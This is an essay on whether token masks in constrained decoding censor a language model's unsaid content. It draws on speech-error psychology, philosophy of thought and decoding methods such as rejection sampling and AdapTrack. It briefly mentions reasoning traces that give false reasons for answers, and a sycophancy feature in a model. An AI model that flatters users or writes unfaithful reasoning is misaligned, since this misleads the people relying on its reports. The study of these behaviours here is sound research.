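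A model's explicit verdict on whether a word was imposed may depend more on the word's meaning than on how surprising it was. In the visa example, a forced "yes" agrees with "You do" but contradicts "I can't tell without knowing your nationality". Llama's verdicts about prefills didn't use its representation of surprise, so a similar model might accept "yes" in the first case and disown it in the second, even if the word had the same probability in both. An opening brace forced before "The answer is 14" would also be surprising, but it makes no claim for the model to disown.

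### Testing masks directly

No published experiment seems to have asked a model whether a token mask had changed its reply. *Decoding-Level Taboo* (Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues, 2026) comes close. Its software forbids the model's most likely token, or its few most likely ones, whenever the model is about to start a new word. The paper measures how much less likely the replacement is than the model's first choice. With only the top token forbidden, the chat version of Qwen2.5-7B still solved 48 percent of the school math problems it had solved without the mask, compared with 8 percent for the base version. These scores measure how well a model performs under a mask, which it could do without showing any sign that it had noticed the mask.

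A direct test could use yes/no questions like the one about visas. The model would answer under a mask and then, in a new turn without one, say whether the software had stopped it from writing something else and, if so, what. Researchers could compare its account with unmasked replies sampled for the same question. They would need questions with a wide range of feasible masses, and forced answers that agree with the unmasked replies as well as ones that contradict them at the same level of surprise. The follow-up question should allow a reply in ordinary prose, because Macar and colleagues found that a rigid answer format suppressed Gemma's reports of injected concepts.

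The test would also need two controls that *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) applied to eight models, though that study changed features inside the networks and, despite its title, didn't mask tokens. The first control is a sham intervention, which here would be a mask that forbids only tokens the model was very unlikely to choose. The second is an observer model that sees only the transcript. If the observer could spot forced answers as accurately as the tested model, the tested model's success would be no evidence that it had used its earlier hidden states.

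If the first model did better, the researchers could inject the concept of "yes" into the hidden states at the question, as Lindsey did with "bread", without changing the text. If the model had disowned its "yes" before the injection and accepted it afterward, it would be relying on something stored before the mask acted. To show that what was stored was the hedge itself, the researchers would also need to find that the model described the hedge more accurately than the observer could, and that its description changed when they changed the stored state.

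## What do people do when they stop themselves from saying a word?

People sometimes have a word ready and stop themselves from saying it. Psychologists can test for this, so "had and suppressed" has a clearer meaning for human speech than for language models. In other cases, the grammar of a language shapes what people prepare to say, so there is nothing to suppress.

### From message to speech

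*Monitoring and self-repair in speech* (Levelt, 1983) describes speaking as a series of stages. The speaker first forms a message, such as the intention to tell a listener that the next dot is blue, then formulates it by finding the words, putting them in grammatical order and working out their sounds. This produces instructions for the mouth, which Levelt equates with inner speech. Articulation turns the instructions into sound.

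A monitor checks words both before and after the speaker says them. In Levelt's account, speakers understand their own inner speech the way they understand other people's speech, and they compare its meaning with the message they started from. If the message was "blue" and the inner speech contains "red", they can stop and start again. Levelt thinks speakers have little or no access to the steps between the message and the inner speech.

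Levelt based this partly on recordings of 53 Dutch speakers describing patterns of coloured dots, who corrected or interrupted themselves 959 times. In 399 cases they fixed an error, as in "straight on red, or sorry, straight on black". In 290 they replaced something accurate with something clearer or more fitting. Another 236 were covert repairs, in which the speaker hesitated or repeated a word but changed nothing. Levelt took many of these as signs that the speaker had checked a word before saying it. But he acknowledged that it is almost always impossible to tell what the speaker was checking for, and that some covert repairs could be false alarms.

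The timing of corrections is better evidence of an inner check. Gauvin and Hartsuiker (2020) report in *Towards a New Model of Verbal Monitoring* that speakers would need an estimated 350 to 400 milliseconds to hear their own error, recognise it and stop. Yet many interruptions come only about 140 milliseconds after the error begins. A speaker may say only "v-" before switching to "horizontal". People also notice errors when they recite tongue twisters silently.

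Researchers still disagree about how the check works. Some patients understand speech well but miss their own errors. One woman who had lost almost all ability to understand speech still corrected many of her own pronunciation mistakes. Levelt's theory has trouble explaining both cases, because in it people use the same comprehension system for their own speech and other people's. In rival theories, the brain detects a conflict between competing words, or checks the commands it sends to the mouth against a prediction of their result. But *Cerebellar and Cortical Correlates of Internal and External Speech Error Monitoring* reports a consensus that some kind of inner check exists.

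### Slips that nobody made

To study words that speakers hold back, researchers need to know which words those are. Motley and Baars solved this in the 1970s by inducing particular slips of the tongue. Participants silently read several word pairs with the same two initial sounds, such as "barred dorm" and "bought dog", then read aloud a pair with those sounds swapped, such as "darn bore". Some people say "barn door" instead.

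Motley, Camden and Baars used this method in 1982 to induce obscene slips. "Tool kits" can turn into "cool tits", while "tool carts" can only turn into the harmless "cool tarts". Gauvin and Hartsuiker report that participants made fewer taboo slips than neutral ones. Motley's team also measured the galvanic skin response, a change in the skin's electrical conductance that accompanies emotional arousal. It was higher for pairs that could produce a taboo slip, even when participants read them correctly.

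The lower number of taboo slips has two possible explanations. Speakers may form taboo slips as often as other slips but stop more of them, or they may form fewer to begin with. There is a similar dispute about why slips produce real words more often than nonsense. *Lexical Bias in Phonological Speech Errors* describes the two main accounts. In one, speakers catch the nonsense before saying it, which is censoring. In the other, feedback between sounds and words makes nonsense less likely to arise, which is shaping. In both disputes, we can't distinguish censoring from shaping by counting errors.

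The skin response is useful evidence because it was measured on trials in which nobody said anything rude. If taboo slips never formed on those trials, the two kinds of word pair should have produced the same response. The experiment suggests that to say someone had a word and suppressed it, we should have evidence that the word was active at the time, apart from anything the person said then or later. Levelt's covert repairs don't meet this standard, because a pause doesn't show which word the speaker was about to say.

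The experiment identifies the word by comparing pairs that differ mainly in the slip they invite, since a skin response alone doesn't identify a word either. The response may depend on the word's sound as well as its meaning. In *Swearing, Euphemisms, and Linguistic Relativity*, Bowers and Pleydell-Pearce (2011) found that people had stronger skin responses when reading swear words aloud than when reading euphemisms for them.

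### Evidence from the brain

Severens, Janssens and colleagues used EEG, which records electrical activity at the scalp, to look for signs that people were stopping themselves. In their 2011 study, *When the brain tames the tongue*, a negative wave about 600 milliseconds after the cue to speak was larger for pairs designed to prompt a taboo slip. However, participants made slips on only about 1 percent of trials, and more of those slips were taboo than neutral. The slip counts therefore don't show that people were catching more of the taboo ones.

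*Functional mechanisms involved in the internal inhibition of taboo words* (Severens, Kühn and colleagues, 2011) reports a brain-imaging study of whether people hold back taboo words using the brain areas that stop an action in response to an outside signal, or also areas involved in self-control. The right inferior frontal gyrus was more active on taboo trials than on neutral ones. Other research links this area to stopping in response to an outside signal, so the researchers concluded that people internalise the social rule against such words, which then works like a stop signal.

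Wagner-Altendorf, Gottschlich and colleagues (2020), in *The Suppression of Taboo Word Spoonerisms Is Associated With Altered Medial Frontal Negativity*, ran a similar EEG experiment in German. They gave 32 students 152 word pairs of each kind. The students averaged 0.65 taboo slips and 1.38 neutral ones, a statistically significant difference. In the 25 students with usable recordings, taboo trials produced a larger negative wave at the front of the head than neutral ones did, 600 to 800 milliseconds after the word pair appeared.

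The EEG result is weak. The overall difference between taboo and neutral trials was not significant (p = 0.094), although its size varied significantly across the scalp. Only one of six electrodes showed a significant difference on its own. The researchers also chose the time window by looking for where the two conditions differed most, which makes a chance difference more likely to appear significant. The timing doesn't match the earlier study by Severens and colleagues, which found a difference after the cue to speak but not after the word pair. Wagner-Altendorf and colleagues found the reverse and suggest that the different word lists may explain this.

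Even the finding that people make fewer taboo slips doesn't always replicate. *Running away from phonological ambiguity, we stumble upon our words* (Thieffry, Olyff and colleagues, 2023) tested 55 people in French on 32 pairs of each kind. It recorded only 37 slips in about 3,500 trials and found no significant difference between the two kinds. With so few slips, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

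*Predictive Coding and Internal Error Correction in Speech Production* (Teghipco, Okada and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by studying only error-free trials. In a scanner, 34 people silently mouthed tongue twisters or imagined saying them, then reported whether they had made a mistake. On trials reported as correct, an area on the left side of the brain involved in processing words was more active when the likely slip was a taboo word than when it was an ordinary word. The researchers interpret this as the brain correcting errors internally. However, there was no such difference when the likely slip was a nonsense word, though an earlier study had suggested there would be. Teghipco and colleagues also describe strong direct evidence of internal correction as sparse.

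Reading could also explain some of the traces. *Lexical Bias in Phonological Speech Errors* points out that the slip task involves a lot of silent reading, so an effect attributed to speaking may come from perception. A participant might notice the rude phrase hidden in "tool kits" without ever having been about to say it, and the trace would then come from a word the person had only thought of.

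There is some evidence that people do prepare wrong words for speech. *What the brain does before the tongue slips* (2007) found distinctive brain activity before people spoke an induced slip, and located it in the supplementary motor area, which helps to plan movements. The paper's proposed explanation is that two speech plans were active at once, the correct one and the slip. Since these participants did make the slip, this shows only that a wrong plan can be active before speech. A wrong plan may also be active on some trials when people say the correct words.

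Even then, the participant would not have wanted to say the suppressed phrase, which comes from swapping two sounds and has no message behind it. A guest who thinks the soup is awful but calls it "interesting" is suppressing a judgement, which they could have put into many different words. Levelt's model handles the two cases separately because it assumes that the message comes before the words, an order that the philosopher Daniel Dennett disputes.

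### Trying not to think of a white bear

The guest can keep thinking that the soup is awful. Suppressing the thought is a different task, which Daniel Wegner and three colleagues studied in 1987. They asked students to say aloud whatever came to mind for five minutes while trying not to think of a white bear, and to ring a bell if they did. The students thought of the bear more than once a minute on average. When the researchers then told them to think of it, these students did so more often than students who had been told to think of it from the start.

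The participants were free to say "white bear" at any time, so the rule restricted only their thoughts. For a language model, the closest parallel is Lindsey's instruction not to think about aquariums, rather than a mask.

### When grammar decides what to prepare

Grammar can change what people prepare to say without making them hold anything back. The psychologist Dan Slobin described this in 1987 as "thinking for speaking". When Turkish speakers describe a past event, they normally have to choose between verb endings that distinguish what they witnessed from what they inferred or heard about. English verbs have no such endings, so an English speaker can say "he fell" without considering how they know. When English speakers leave out how they know, they usually aren't suppressing it, because they never needed to prepare it.

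Anna Papafragou, Justin Hulbert and John Trueswell found evidence for Slobin's idea in 2008 by tracking the eyes of English and Greek speakers as they watched short animations. English verbs of motion usually express the manner of movement, as in "skate" or "slide", while Greek ones more often express the path, as in "approach" or "enter". When participants were preparing to describe a scene, they looked early on at whatever their language's verbs usually express, so the two groups differed within the first second of movement. When participants only had to memorise the scene, the two groups looked at much the same things while the movement lasted.

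A 2002 experiment by Silvia Gennari and colleagues suggests that these effects are limited. They showed 36 filmed movements to speakers of English and Spanish, which differ in much the same way as English and Greek. Both groups recognised the films equally well afterwards, whether or not they had described them. Language affected how similar the participants judged the movements to be, but only if they had described the films first. Preparing to speak can therefore direct attention to some features of a scene without removing the others from memory.

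### How far the comparison with masking goes

Comparing a mask to a speaker who holds back a word is only an analogy. The speaker's own monitor checks the word, using what the speaker means to say and the social situation, whereas software outside the network applies a mask. The results can also be opposite, since a participant who avoids the taboo slip says "tool kits" as intended, while the mask in the yes/no example removes what the model was most likely to write.

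The human monitor can respond to meaning. Levelt's speakers replaced phrases that were correct but ambiguous, which they could do only by considering what a listener would understand. But some checks seem to depend more on form. In *Halting in Single Word Production*, people naming pictures found it harder to stop when the stop signal sounded like the picture's name, but similarity in meaning made no difference. A token mask checks only form, so a mask that forbade an obscene word would allow a euphemism for it and would also block harmless uses of the word, such as "tits" in a bird guide.

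Self-monitoring and masking also differ in how much of the blocked text already exists. In Levelt's model, the monitor checks finished instructions for pronouncing the words, probably a phrase at a time, while a mask acts on the score for a single token. The analogy is closest when the network's hidden states already represent the blocked word, as they seem to with some planned rhymes. It is much weaker for a blocked paragraph, although people who stop themselves from saying the first word of a complaint haven't put the rest into words yet either. They may already know what the complaint is, whereas the network may or may not represent anything comparable.

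A speaker who catches a word before saying it can rephrase the message or say nothing, if there is time. Nooteboom and Quené (2019), in *Temporal aspects of self-monitoring for speech errors*, found that stopping after an internal error takes longer than starting to say the wrong word. They conclude that covert repairs are rare, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people silently remove many taboo slips. A model under hard masking has no chance to reconsider before the next token, and it can stop only if the grammar allows the text to end there. It can reword only in later text, where the grammar permits.

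Thinking for speaking resembles a format request more than a mask. Turkish speakers know their grammar, so they can consider how they learned of an event before they reach the verb that marks this. A model whose prompt lists the required fields can likewise prepare for them from the first token. If the format appears only in the mask, the model can adjust only after forced tokens start to appear in the text.

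## What would make an unsaid word a thought?

Suppose a user asks a model "Do I need a visa?", a mask forces the answer "yes", and researchers find the word "depends" active in the model's hidden states just before the mask acted. They would still have to decide whether the model had thought that the answer depends on something. Philosophers disagree about what a thought is, and the same hidden states would count as one on some of the main accounts but not on others.

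### Thoughts as active states

People believe many things that they aren't thinking about. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers notes that he believes Paris is the capital of France even when he is asleep. Philosophers call such a belief dispositional. If he judges that France has won more medals than Australia, he has an occurrent thought, which happens at a particular time. Chalmers suggests that a neural network's occurrent states would be in its activations, which include the hidden states, and its dispositional states would be in its weights, the numbers set during training.

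On the occurrent view, the model thought "it depends" if, when the mask acted, a state with that content was active and affected the network's processing. An active word isn't enough. As Chalmers notes, the concepts "kill" and "humans" would be active in a system that represented "Kill humans" and also in one that represented "Don't kill humans". Similarly, "depends" and "nationality" could both be active whether the network represented that the answer depends on nationality or that it doesn't. The network would also need to take some attitude to that content, such as judging it to be true, supposing it for the sake of argument, or representing it only as something the user believes.

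Chalmers imagines software that keeps a "thought log" of a system's attitudes. His sample log for a chess program contains the goal of winning and a judgement, with 0.8 confidence, that moving the queen to f8 will win. A log for the visa question would need an entry such as "Judge: whether this user needs a visa depends on nationality". Current tools mostly list active words or features.

Most theories of what a state represents rely on information, use or both. Under the information principle, a state represents something if it reliably occurs when that thing is present, and under the use principle, if it drives processing and behaviour directed at that thing. Chalmers describes a study that found both kinds of evidence in a network trained on the board game Othello. The researchers could use probes to detect from the hidden states whether a square held a black or a white tile. When they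 changed the state for a black tile into the state for a white one, the network made moves that suited a white tile.

For the visa question, researchers could look for a state that appears when the user leaves out their nationality and disappears when the user includes it. They could then remove that state and force the model to answer "yes". If the state represented the hedge, the model should be less likely to mention nationality once it could write freely again.

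A state that only made the model more likely to hedge wouldn't count as a thought. Chalmers makes a similar point about a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when the model was sycophantic. A model can flatter a user without having the concept of flattery, and it could hedge without representing what the answer depends on. Researchers would also have to show that the network had combined the right concepts. Chalmers cites work by Feng and colleagues, who could tell from a network's hidden states that it had linked "Greg" and "Italy" in the proposition that Greg lives in Italy. A similar probe might show whether the model had linked "visa" and "nationality".

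The score of 0.70 for "It" fails these tests. "It" could open many different sentences, and the score affected only the draw for the next token. A planned word has a better claim to being a thought, like the "rabbit" that shaped Claude 3.5 Haiku's line of verse before the model wrote it. The best argument for the occurrent view is that such a state can influence the text whether or not the word ever appears. The view also fits the taboo-slip experiments, in which the evidence for a word had to come from something other than the person's speech.

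Critics can object that these tests are too easy to pass. A thermostat has a state that tracks the temperature and uses it to reach a target, but hardly anyone would say it thinks. Chalmers accepts that thermostats have representations and goals. He proposes calling such states "generalized propositional attitudes", which don't require a mind, and treats whether AI systems have genuine beliefs as a separate question. This reply is enough to decide whether a mask censored something, because censoring requires only that the content had already formed. It doesn't show that the content was a thought in the sense that people have thoughts.

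### Thoughts as dispositions

Metaphysicians in the 1990s used "mask" for something very close to a token mask. A fragile glass wrapped in packing material won't break when struck, though it seems as fragile as before. This is a problem for the simplest analysis of fragility as a disposition, which is that a fragile glass would break if struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) credits this kind of example to Johnston, who called the packing a masker, and Bird, who called it an antidote.

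Packing leaves the glass's disposition to break in place but blocks the process by which a blow would break it. Other interventions remove the disposition itself. David Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* (1997) gives the example of glassblowers, who anneal a new joint to make it less fragile. The encyclopedia also describes a live electrical wire attached to a device that makes the wire dead whenever a conductor is about to touch it, so the wire loses its disposition just when someone would test it.

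A token mask works like packing around a fragile glass, because it leaves the network's scores unchanged and blocks only the step from scores to text. On the dispositional view, the model was still disposed to say "It depends" while it was writing "yes".

Choi and Gundersen deny that the packed glass is still disposed to break when struck. They argue that it is disposed only to break when struck without packing. By the same reasoning, the masked model would be disposed to say "It depends" only when there is no mask. The usual reply is to imagine an exact copy of the glass without packing. The copy is clearly disposed to break when struck, and if dispositions depend only on what an object is like in itself, the packed glass must have the same disposition. With software, the copy can be real. A company can run the same weights on two servers, one with a mask and one without, and both will compute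 the same scores for the same question. This makes it natural to ascribe the same disposition to both, as long as we don't count the mask as part of the thing that has the disposition.

Philosophers call something a mimicker if it makes an object behave as though it had a disposition it lacks. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it would break when struck if someone who hates styrofoam tore it apart whenever he heard it being struck. That person would be a mimicker. The same token mask is a masker for "It depends" and, to a large extent, a mimicker for "yes", because the model had only a slight disposition to say "yes" but says it most of the time under the mask. Lewis answers the styrofoam case by saying that a fragile thing has to break through a direct, standard process, and someone tearing it up doesn't count. We could likewise discount a "yes" that appears because software removed nearly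 everything else.

Dispositions also come in degrees, as Manley and Wasserman stress. A model can be strongly disposed to hedge but only weakly disposed to hedge in any particular words. If each token of a 50-token reply has a probability of 0.9, the exact reply has a probability of 0.9^50, or about 0.5 percent. So the mask mainly blocks a disposition to hedge in some way, unless the software always picks the most likely token.

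However, a disposition can exist without anything happening. A glass on a shelf is fragile even if it never starts to break. Chalmers notes that anyone who believes p arguably also has a dispositional belief in "p or q" for every q, which gives each of us infinitely many such beliefs. But nobody has had infinitely many thoughts. So even if the model was disposed to say "It depends", the mask didn't necessarily interrupt a thought.

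A defender can reply that beliefs matter more here than passing thoughts. In *Dispositions* (1998), Mumford says that to have a belief is to be disposed to behave appropriately in certain circumstances. A travel agent who knows that visa rules depend on nationality still believes it while thinking about lunch. By this standard, a model could believe that the answer depends on nationality even while a mask forces it to say "yes".

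A single high score for "It" would be poor evidence of such a belief, though. The model would also have to hedge when the question was reworded, ask for the missing nationality when it could, and stop hedging once it was told. Models often lack this consistency, as GPT-3.5 did when small changes of wording reversed its opinions. Chalmers suggests treating these cases like the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's "in-between believing", in which a person has no definite belief either way.

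### Thinking in words

The idea that thinking is a silent conversation with oneself goes back at least to Plato. Philosophers now discuss it as inner speech, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inner Speech* (2023) describes as the "little voice in the head" or "thinking in words". The entry leaves open whether inner speech is a form of speech, a form of thought, both or neither.

If some thinking consists of producing words, those words are the thought itself, not a report of one that already exists. A sentence that nobody produces, aloud or silently, is then a thought that nobody had. Frankfort (2024) defends a view of this kind in *Inner speech and the nature of conscious thought*, a thesis that opens with the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's remark that much of what we call mental is really "things that we do". On this view, the model never had the thought "It depends",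 so the mask didn't hide it.

This account fits language models well when they reason at length, because writing the text seems to be part of how they reason. Buckner's *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* goes further and explores using language models as one component of a larger system, where they could perform some of the roles that inner speech has in people.

On the language view, then, it matters a great deal whether the mask covers the reasoning trace or only the final answer. Suppose it covers only the answer. The model writes "This depends on the user's nationality" in its trace, and the mask then forces it to answer "yes". The model has had the thought in words, and the mask has stopped it from telling the user, which is as clear a case of censoring as the view allows. If the mask had also covered the trace and blocked that sentence, the model would never have had the thought.

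However, inner speech may not be thinking at all. *The activity view of inner speech* (2015) argues that talking to oneself is a kind of speaking, with the same range of functions as speaking aloud. We might do it to remind or encourage ourselves, and it need not be what makes conscious thought possible. Gregory (2024), in *What inner speech is, and why philosophy is waking up to it*, notes that some people have no inner voice, and they presumably still think. Vicente and Jorba (2019) argue that there are "bare thoughts", which we can know directly even when no imagined words accompany them.

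Theories of speech production, including Levelt's, have mostly treated language as a way of communicating concepts that aren't in words. *Talking to Ourselves* acknowledges that current models still largely do so, though it favours natural language as a language of thought.

Models also work out some steps without writing them, as Claude did with "spider" in the question about legs. Chalmers adds that reasoning traces are often incomplete and sometimes contain false reasons for an answer, so some of what produces the answer must be outside the text.

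These objections defeat the claim that all thinking is in words, but Frankfort allows that some conscious thought may not involve language. His weaker view is still convincing for a blocked paragraph of reasoning, because most of that reasoning existed nowhere outside the words the model would have written. But on this view, the model could still have had the short thought "it depends" without words.

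### Words without an author

All three accounts so far can seem to imply that someone inside the speaker decides what to say. Dennett, in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), calls this imagined figure the Central Meaner and argues that it doesn't exist. He thinks Levelt's theory keeps this figure as the "Conceptualizer", the component that forms the message before other components put it into words.

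Dennett imagines the Conceptualizer deciding to insult someone and telling its staff to say that the person's feet are too big. If the order is already in English, the staff have almost nothing left to do. If it is in some inner code, something must have composed it in that code. Either way, composing the order is the hard part of speaking, and the theory doesn't explain how it happens.

According to Real Sciences' *Dilemma of speech production*, Dennett's alternative is that many small processes, which he calls demons, compete and collaborate to produce speech without a central author. Slips of the tongue suggest that words do compete. In an example Dennett takes from Levelt, a speaker says the competition is "a little stougher", apparently because "stiffer" and "tougher" were both candidates.

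A table of next-token probabilities looks rather like the competition among words that Dennett describes, with the mask removing the leading candidates. On his account, this needn't frustrate an intention, because the competition helps to settle what the speaker means. The resemblance is loose, since the scores are the output of a finished computation, whereas Dennett's candidates influence one another as they compete. Planning also poses a problem for his account. If a model has settled on "rabbit" before it starts the line, something in the network sets a target for the other words. Dennett could reply that "rabbit" won an earlier round of the competition, and that a target can arise without an author to choose it.

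### Editing the experience or the memory

Dennett also questions whether there is always a fact about when someone had an experience. In *Time and the Observer* (1992), Dennett and Kinsbourne imagine that you see a long-haired woman jog past and a minute later sincerely report that she wore glasses. She didn't, and your mistake comes from an old memory of a different woman.

They describe two ways this could happen. In a "Stalinesque" revision, named after Stalin's show trials, your brain adds the glasses before the scene becomes conscious, so you experience a woman with glasses. They compare this to the tape delay that lets censors bleep out obscenities before a live programme airs. In an "Orwellian" revision, named after the rewriting of history in *1984*, you first see her without glasses, then your brain replaces the memory.

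Dennett and Kinsbourne discuss an illusion in which a red spot flashes briefly and a green spot flashes 200 milliseconds later in a different place. People see one spot that moves and turns green halfway. The brain can't add the change of colour until it has detected the green spot. Either people don't consciously see anything until the brain has added the change, or they first see two separate spots and immediately forget that they did. We would normally assume that one of these explanations must be true, and Dennett and Kinsbourne use the illusion to test that assumption.

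People asked to press a button as soon as they see red press it too early to have waited for the green spot. This seems to favour the Orwellian story, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a defender of the Stalinesque story can say that they pressed it unconsciously. Both stories fit everything people say and do, and they give the same account of where and when the brain processes each spot. Dennett and Kinsbourne conclude that the difference between the two is only verbal.

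Software can record every hidden state, score and mask in a language model's run. Suppose a mask forces a model to write "yes", and later, without a mask, the model writes that it was about to say "It depends". That statement might be based on a hedge the model represented when it wrote "yes", or the model might have produced the hedge only afterwards. A good enough reading of the recorded states, which later text can't alter, could distinguish the two cases.

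So the record does show when the content formed. Dennett and Kinsbourne say that even in brains, the events that fix content have exact places and times. If someone sees a picture and says "dog", for instance, that content must have been in roughly the language areas of the brain about 100 milliseconds before the word. But they deny that the start of such an event marks the start of awareness. A complete log of a network might show "depends" becoming active at a certain layer, but it would have no separate entry for when the network became conscious of it, if it ever did.

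Their argument therefore matters only if "thought" means conscious thought. The record of the network's states can in principle show whether the mask blocked content that had already formed. But at the moment the mask acts, there may be no answer to whether the model consciously thought "it depends". On their account, some contents fade without any later effect, while others go on to affect memory, behaviour and what people say. A representation of "depends" that persisted in the KV cache and led to a warning later in the conversation would have a better claim to being a conscious thought than one that faded within a layer or two.

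It seems odd that whether the model had a thought could depend on what happened next. In *Escape from the Cartesian Theater*, their reply to commentators, Dennett and Kinsbourne set out the dilemma this complaint raises. If each small judgement in the brain is unconscious, consciousness has to wait for some later stage, and it isn't clear for how long. If each is conscious, we should experience a jumble. They reject the assumption behind both options, that each judgement must be either conscious or unconscious when it occurs. They compare this to an article that circulates by email in many drafts, so that it is somewhat arbitrary which one to call the published version. The comparison is persuasive for consciousness but much less so for content, since each draft has a definite text at any given time.

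### No thoughts, or too many speakers

Some philosophers deny that anything in the network is a thought. Chalmers lists several reasons they might give, for example that thinking requires consciousness or understanding, or that a network trained to predict the next word has no concern for truth.

Scepticism is most convincing about the scores. The 0.70 for "It" is the probability of that word coming next, not the network's confidence that the answer depends on nationality. A loaded die can likewise land on six 70 percent of the time without having any beliefs.

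*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) makes a comparison that also counts against the idea that the model has a hidden opinion. In 20 questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it by asking yes/no questions. A chatbot playing the first role never commits to an object. At any point there is only a set of objects that fit its answers so far, and each new answer makes the set smaller. The paper describes a chatbot's character in the same way, as a superposition of many possible speakers rather than one definite speaker.

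In the visa question, the possible speakers might include a cautious adviser who would begin "It depends" and a brisk one who would say "yes". The mask rules out the cautious adviser, much as an answer in the game rules out some of the objects. If the model hadn't settled on a speaker, "yes" can't misrepresent what the speaker thought. Murray Shanahan's later *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) adds that a user can return to an earlier point in a conversation and take another branch. The continuation that the mask blocked is then a branch nobody has visited. Researchers can't replay a dinner to hear what a quiet guest would have said, but they can visit this branch by running the model again without the mask.

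The image has limits. Shanahan and colleagues say they don't mean that the network explicitly represents these speakers, so the superposition describes what the model could write, not what its hidden states contain. Another of Shanahan's papers, *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), derives the many speakers from random sampling. If the software always picks the most likely token, a given prompt leads to only one conversation, and the image is much less apt. Models can also narrow the possibilities early, as Llama's chat version did when it settled on a topic before its first word.

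A network also has hidden states, and two networks could produce the same probabilities from very different ones. The spider and Othello experiments show that changing a hidden state can change the output in the way we would predict from its apparent content. A sceptic can answer that the algorithm is enough to explain all of this, without any mention of thoughts. Chalmers agrees that such an explanation may be possible in principle, but argues that it would be hard to follow and would miss general patterns, such as systems acting to achieve their goals. If so, the sceptic is right about the score for "It", but the dispute over states that pass both of Chalmers's tests is at least partly about what to call them.

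### Verdicts on three kinds of blocked text

The accounts disagree most about a word that the network already represents when the mask acts.

| Account | Single token ("It") | Planned word ("depends") | Full continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrent state | No thought; only a score for a word | A thought if the state represents that the answer depends on something and the network uses it that way | No thought beyond any parts already represented |
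| Disposition | A blocked disposition to write the word; no thought need have occurred | A blocked disposition; possibly a belief if the model behaves consistently | A strong disposition to hedge, but usually a weak one towards any exact text |
| Thinking in words | No thought, because the model never wrote it | No thought in words, unless the model wrote it earlier in its reasoning trace | No thought in words |
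| Dennett | A candidate that the mask removed | Content with a definite time; whether it counts as conscious depends on its later effects | No thought, because most of the text was never drafted |
| Scepticism | No thought | No thought, though the state may affect the output | No thought; only one of many possible replies |

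## Does it matter how the forbidden text is prevented?

A token mask blocks "It depends" before the software chooses the reply's first token. The software can instead let the model write the whole reply and then delete it before the user sees it, or let the model start the reply and then backtrack. A developer can also retrain the model so that it rarely gives "It" a high score. Users could get the same answers at the same rates with each method, even though the model writes the forbidden reply in full under some methods and none of it under others.

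### Writing a full draft and deleting it

Rejection sampling is the simplest way to condition exactly. It lets the model write complete texts and discards the invalid ones. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* points out that there is no guarantee of how many drafts this will take. According to *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025), the average time is proportional to 1/G, where G is the probability that an unmasked draft is valid.

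In the example with three binary digits, three of the eight equally likely strings are valid, so G is 3/8. The software therefore needs an average of 8/3 drafts, or about 2.67, for each string it accepts, and deletes the other 1.67. The network runs forward passes to write each deleted draft, which is a complete forbidden string such as 000 or 110. Software that conditions exactly, using the survival function that Alpay and Senturk describe, also produces 001, 010 and 100 equally often but never writes a forbidden string.

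The difference is larger for the yes/no question. With the invented figures used earlier, only 4.2 percent of unmasked replies are just "yes" or "no". Rejection sampling would need about 24 drafts for each accepted answer, and about 17 of the deleted drafts would start with "It". The user would see "no" 86 percent of the time and would never see the explanations.

This is plainly censoring, because the model wrote the hedge and the software deleted it. But the accepted "no" comes from a separate run that started from the prompt alone. The software removed nothing from that run, so the model wrote "no" freely.

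The software could also stop each draft as soon as it breaks the format. This doesn't change the probabilities of the accepted texts, but the model writes less forbidden text. A draft that starts with "It" would end there, before the network had processed the word or computed what came next.

*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes CARS, a method that starts by sampling without constraints, discards invalid drafts, records each invalid beginning and subtracts its probability from later draws. If the model drafts 110, for example, CARS rules out every string that starts with 11, and the chance that the next draft is valid rises from 3/8 to 1/2. The model stops writing invalid strings once CARS has ruled out all five, but the accepted strings have the same probabilities throughout.

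### Starting a text and going back

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes software that lets a model abandon a text partway through. In the paper's example, a model must call the function that computes a matrix's rank in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Without a mask, the model would write the function's old name, "matrix_rank", 57.44 percent of the time and the current name, "linalg.matrix_rank", 19.21 percent of the time. It would write "matrix_power", which does something else, only 0.20 percent of the time.

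The old name no longer works, but a hard mask still allows the token "matrix" because "matrix_power" starts with it. After "matrix_", the model gives "rank" a probability of 99.59 percent. The mask forbids "rank", so the model usually writes "power" instead, and the probability of "matrix_power" rises from 0.20 to 57.70 percent.

AdapTrack uses the forbidden 99.59 percent to recalculate how likely "matrix" should have been, which lowers its probability from 60.46 to 0.55 percent. It then keeps "matrix" with a probability of 0.55/60.46, or about 0.91 percent. Otherwise it deletes the word and draws a different first token, which can lead to "linalg.matrix_rank". Whenever it finds more forbidden continuations, it repeats this check for every earlier token, so it may go back one token or many.

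The researchers tested AdapTrack on 419 function names that another library, TensorFlow, had moved under a longer prefix in an update. DeepSeek Coder 6.7B gave the correct new name 6.0 percent of the time without a mask, 11.0 percent with hard masking and 50.6 percent with AdapTrack. They designed this test to provoke the problem, so the gain is larger than most users would see. On 1,000 real files from GitHub, AdapTrack raised Qwen2.5 Coder 7B's accuracy from 35.6 percent under hard masking to 49.3 percent. On a general set of programming problems, accuracy rose from 64.2 to 69.2 percent. In the function-name tests, AdapTrack ran the network about 20 to 60 percent more often than hard masking.

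The researchers also prove that AdapTrack preserves the relative probabilities of the texts it has explored during a run, but the proof doesn't cover texts it hasn't explored. Working through every possible path in the three-digit example shows that AdapTrack produces 100 with probability 5/18, or about 0.28, on a first run. The correct probability is 1/3 and hard masking gives 1/2, so AdapTrack is much closer but slightly overcorrects.

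When AdapTrack backtracks, the network has already processed "matrix_", and only one nearly certain token is missing from the forbidden name. Much more of the forbidden text exists at that point than when a mask blocks the first word of a long explanation.

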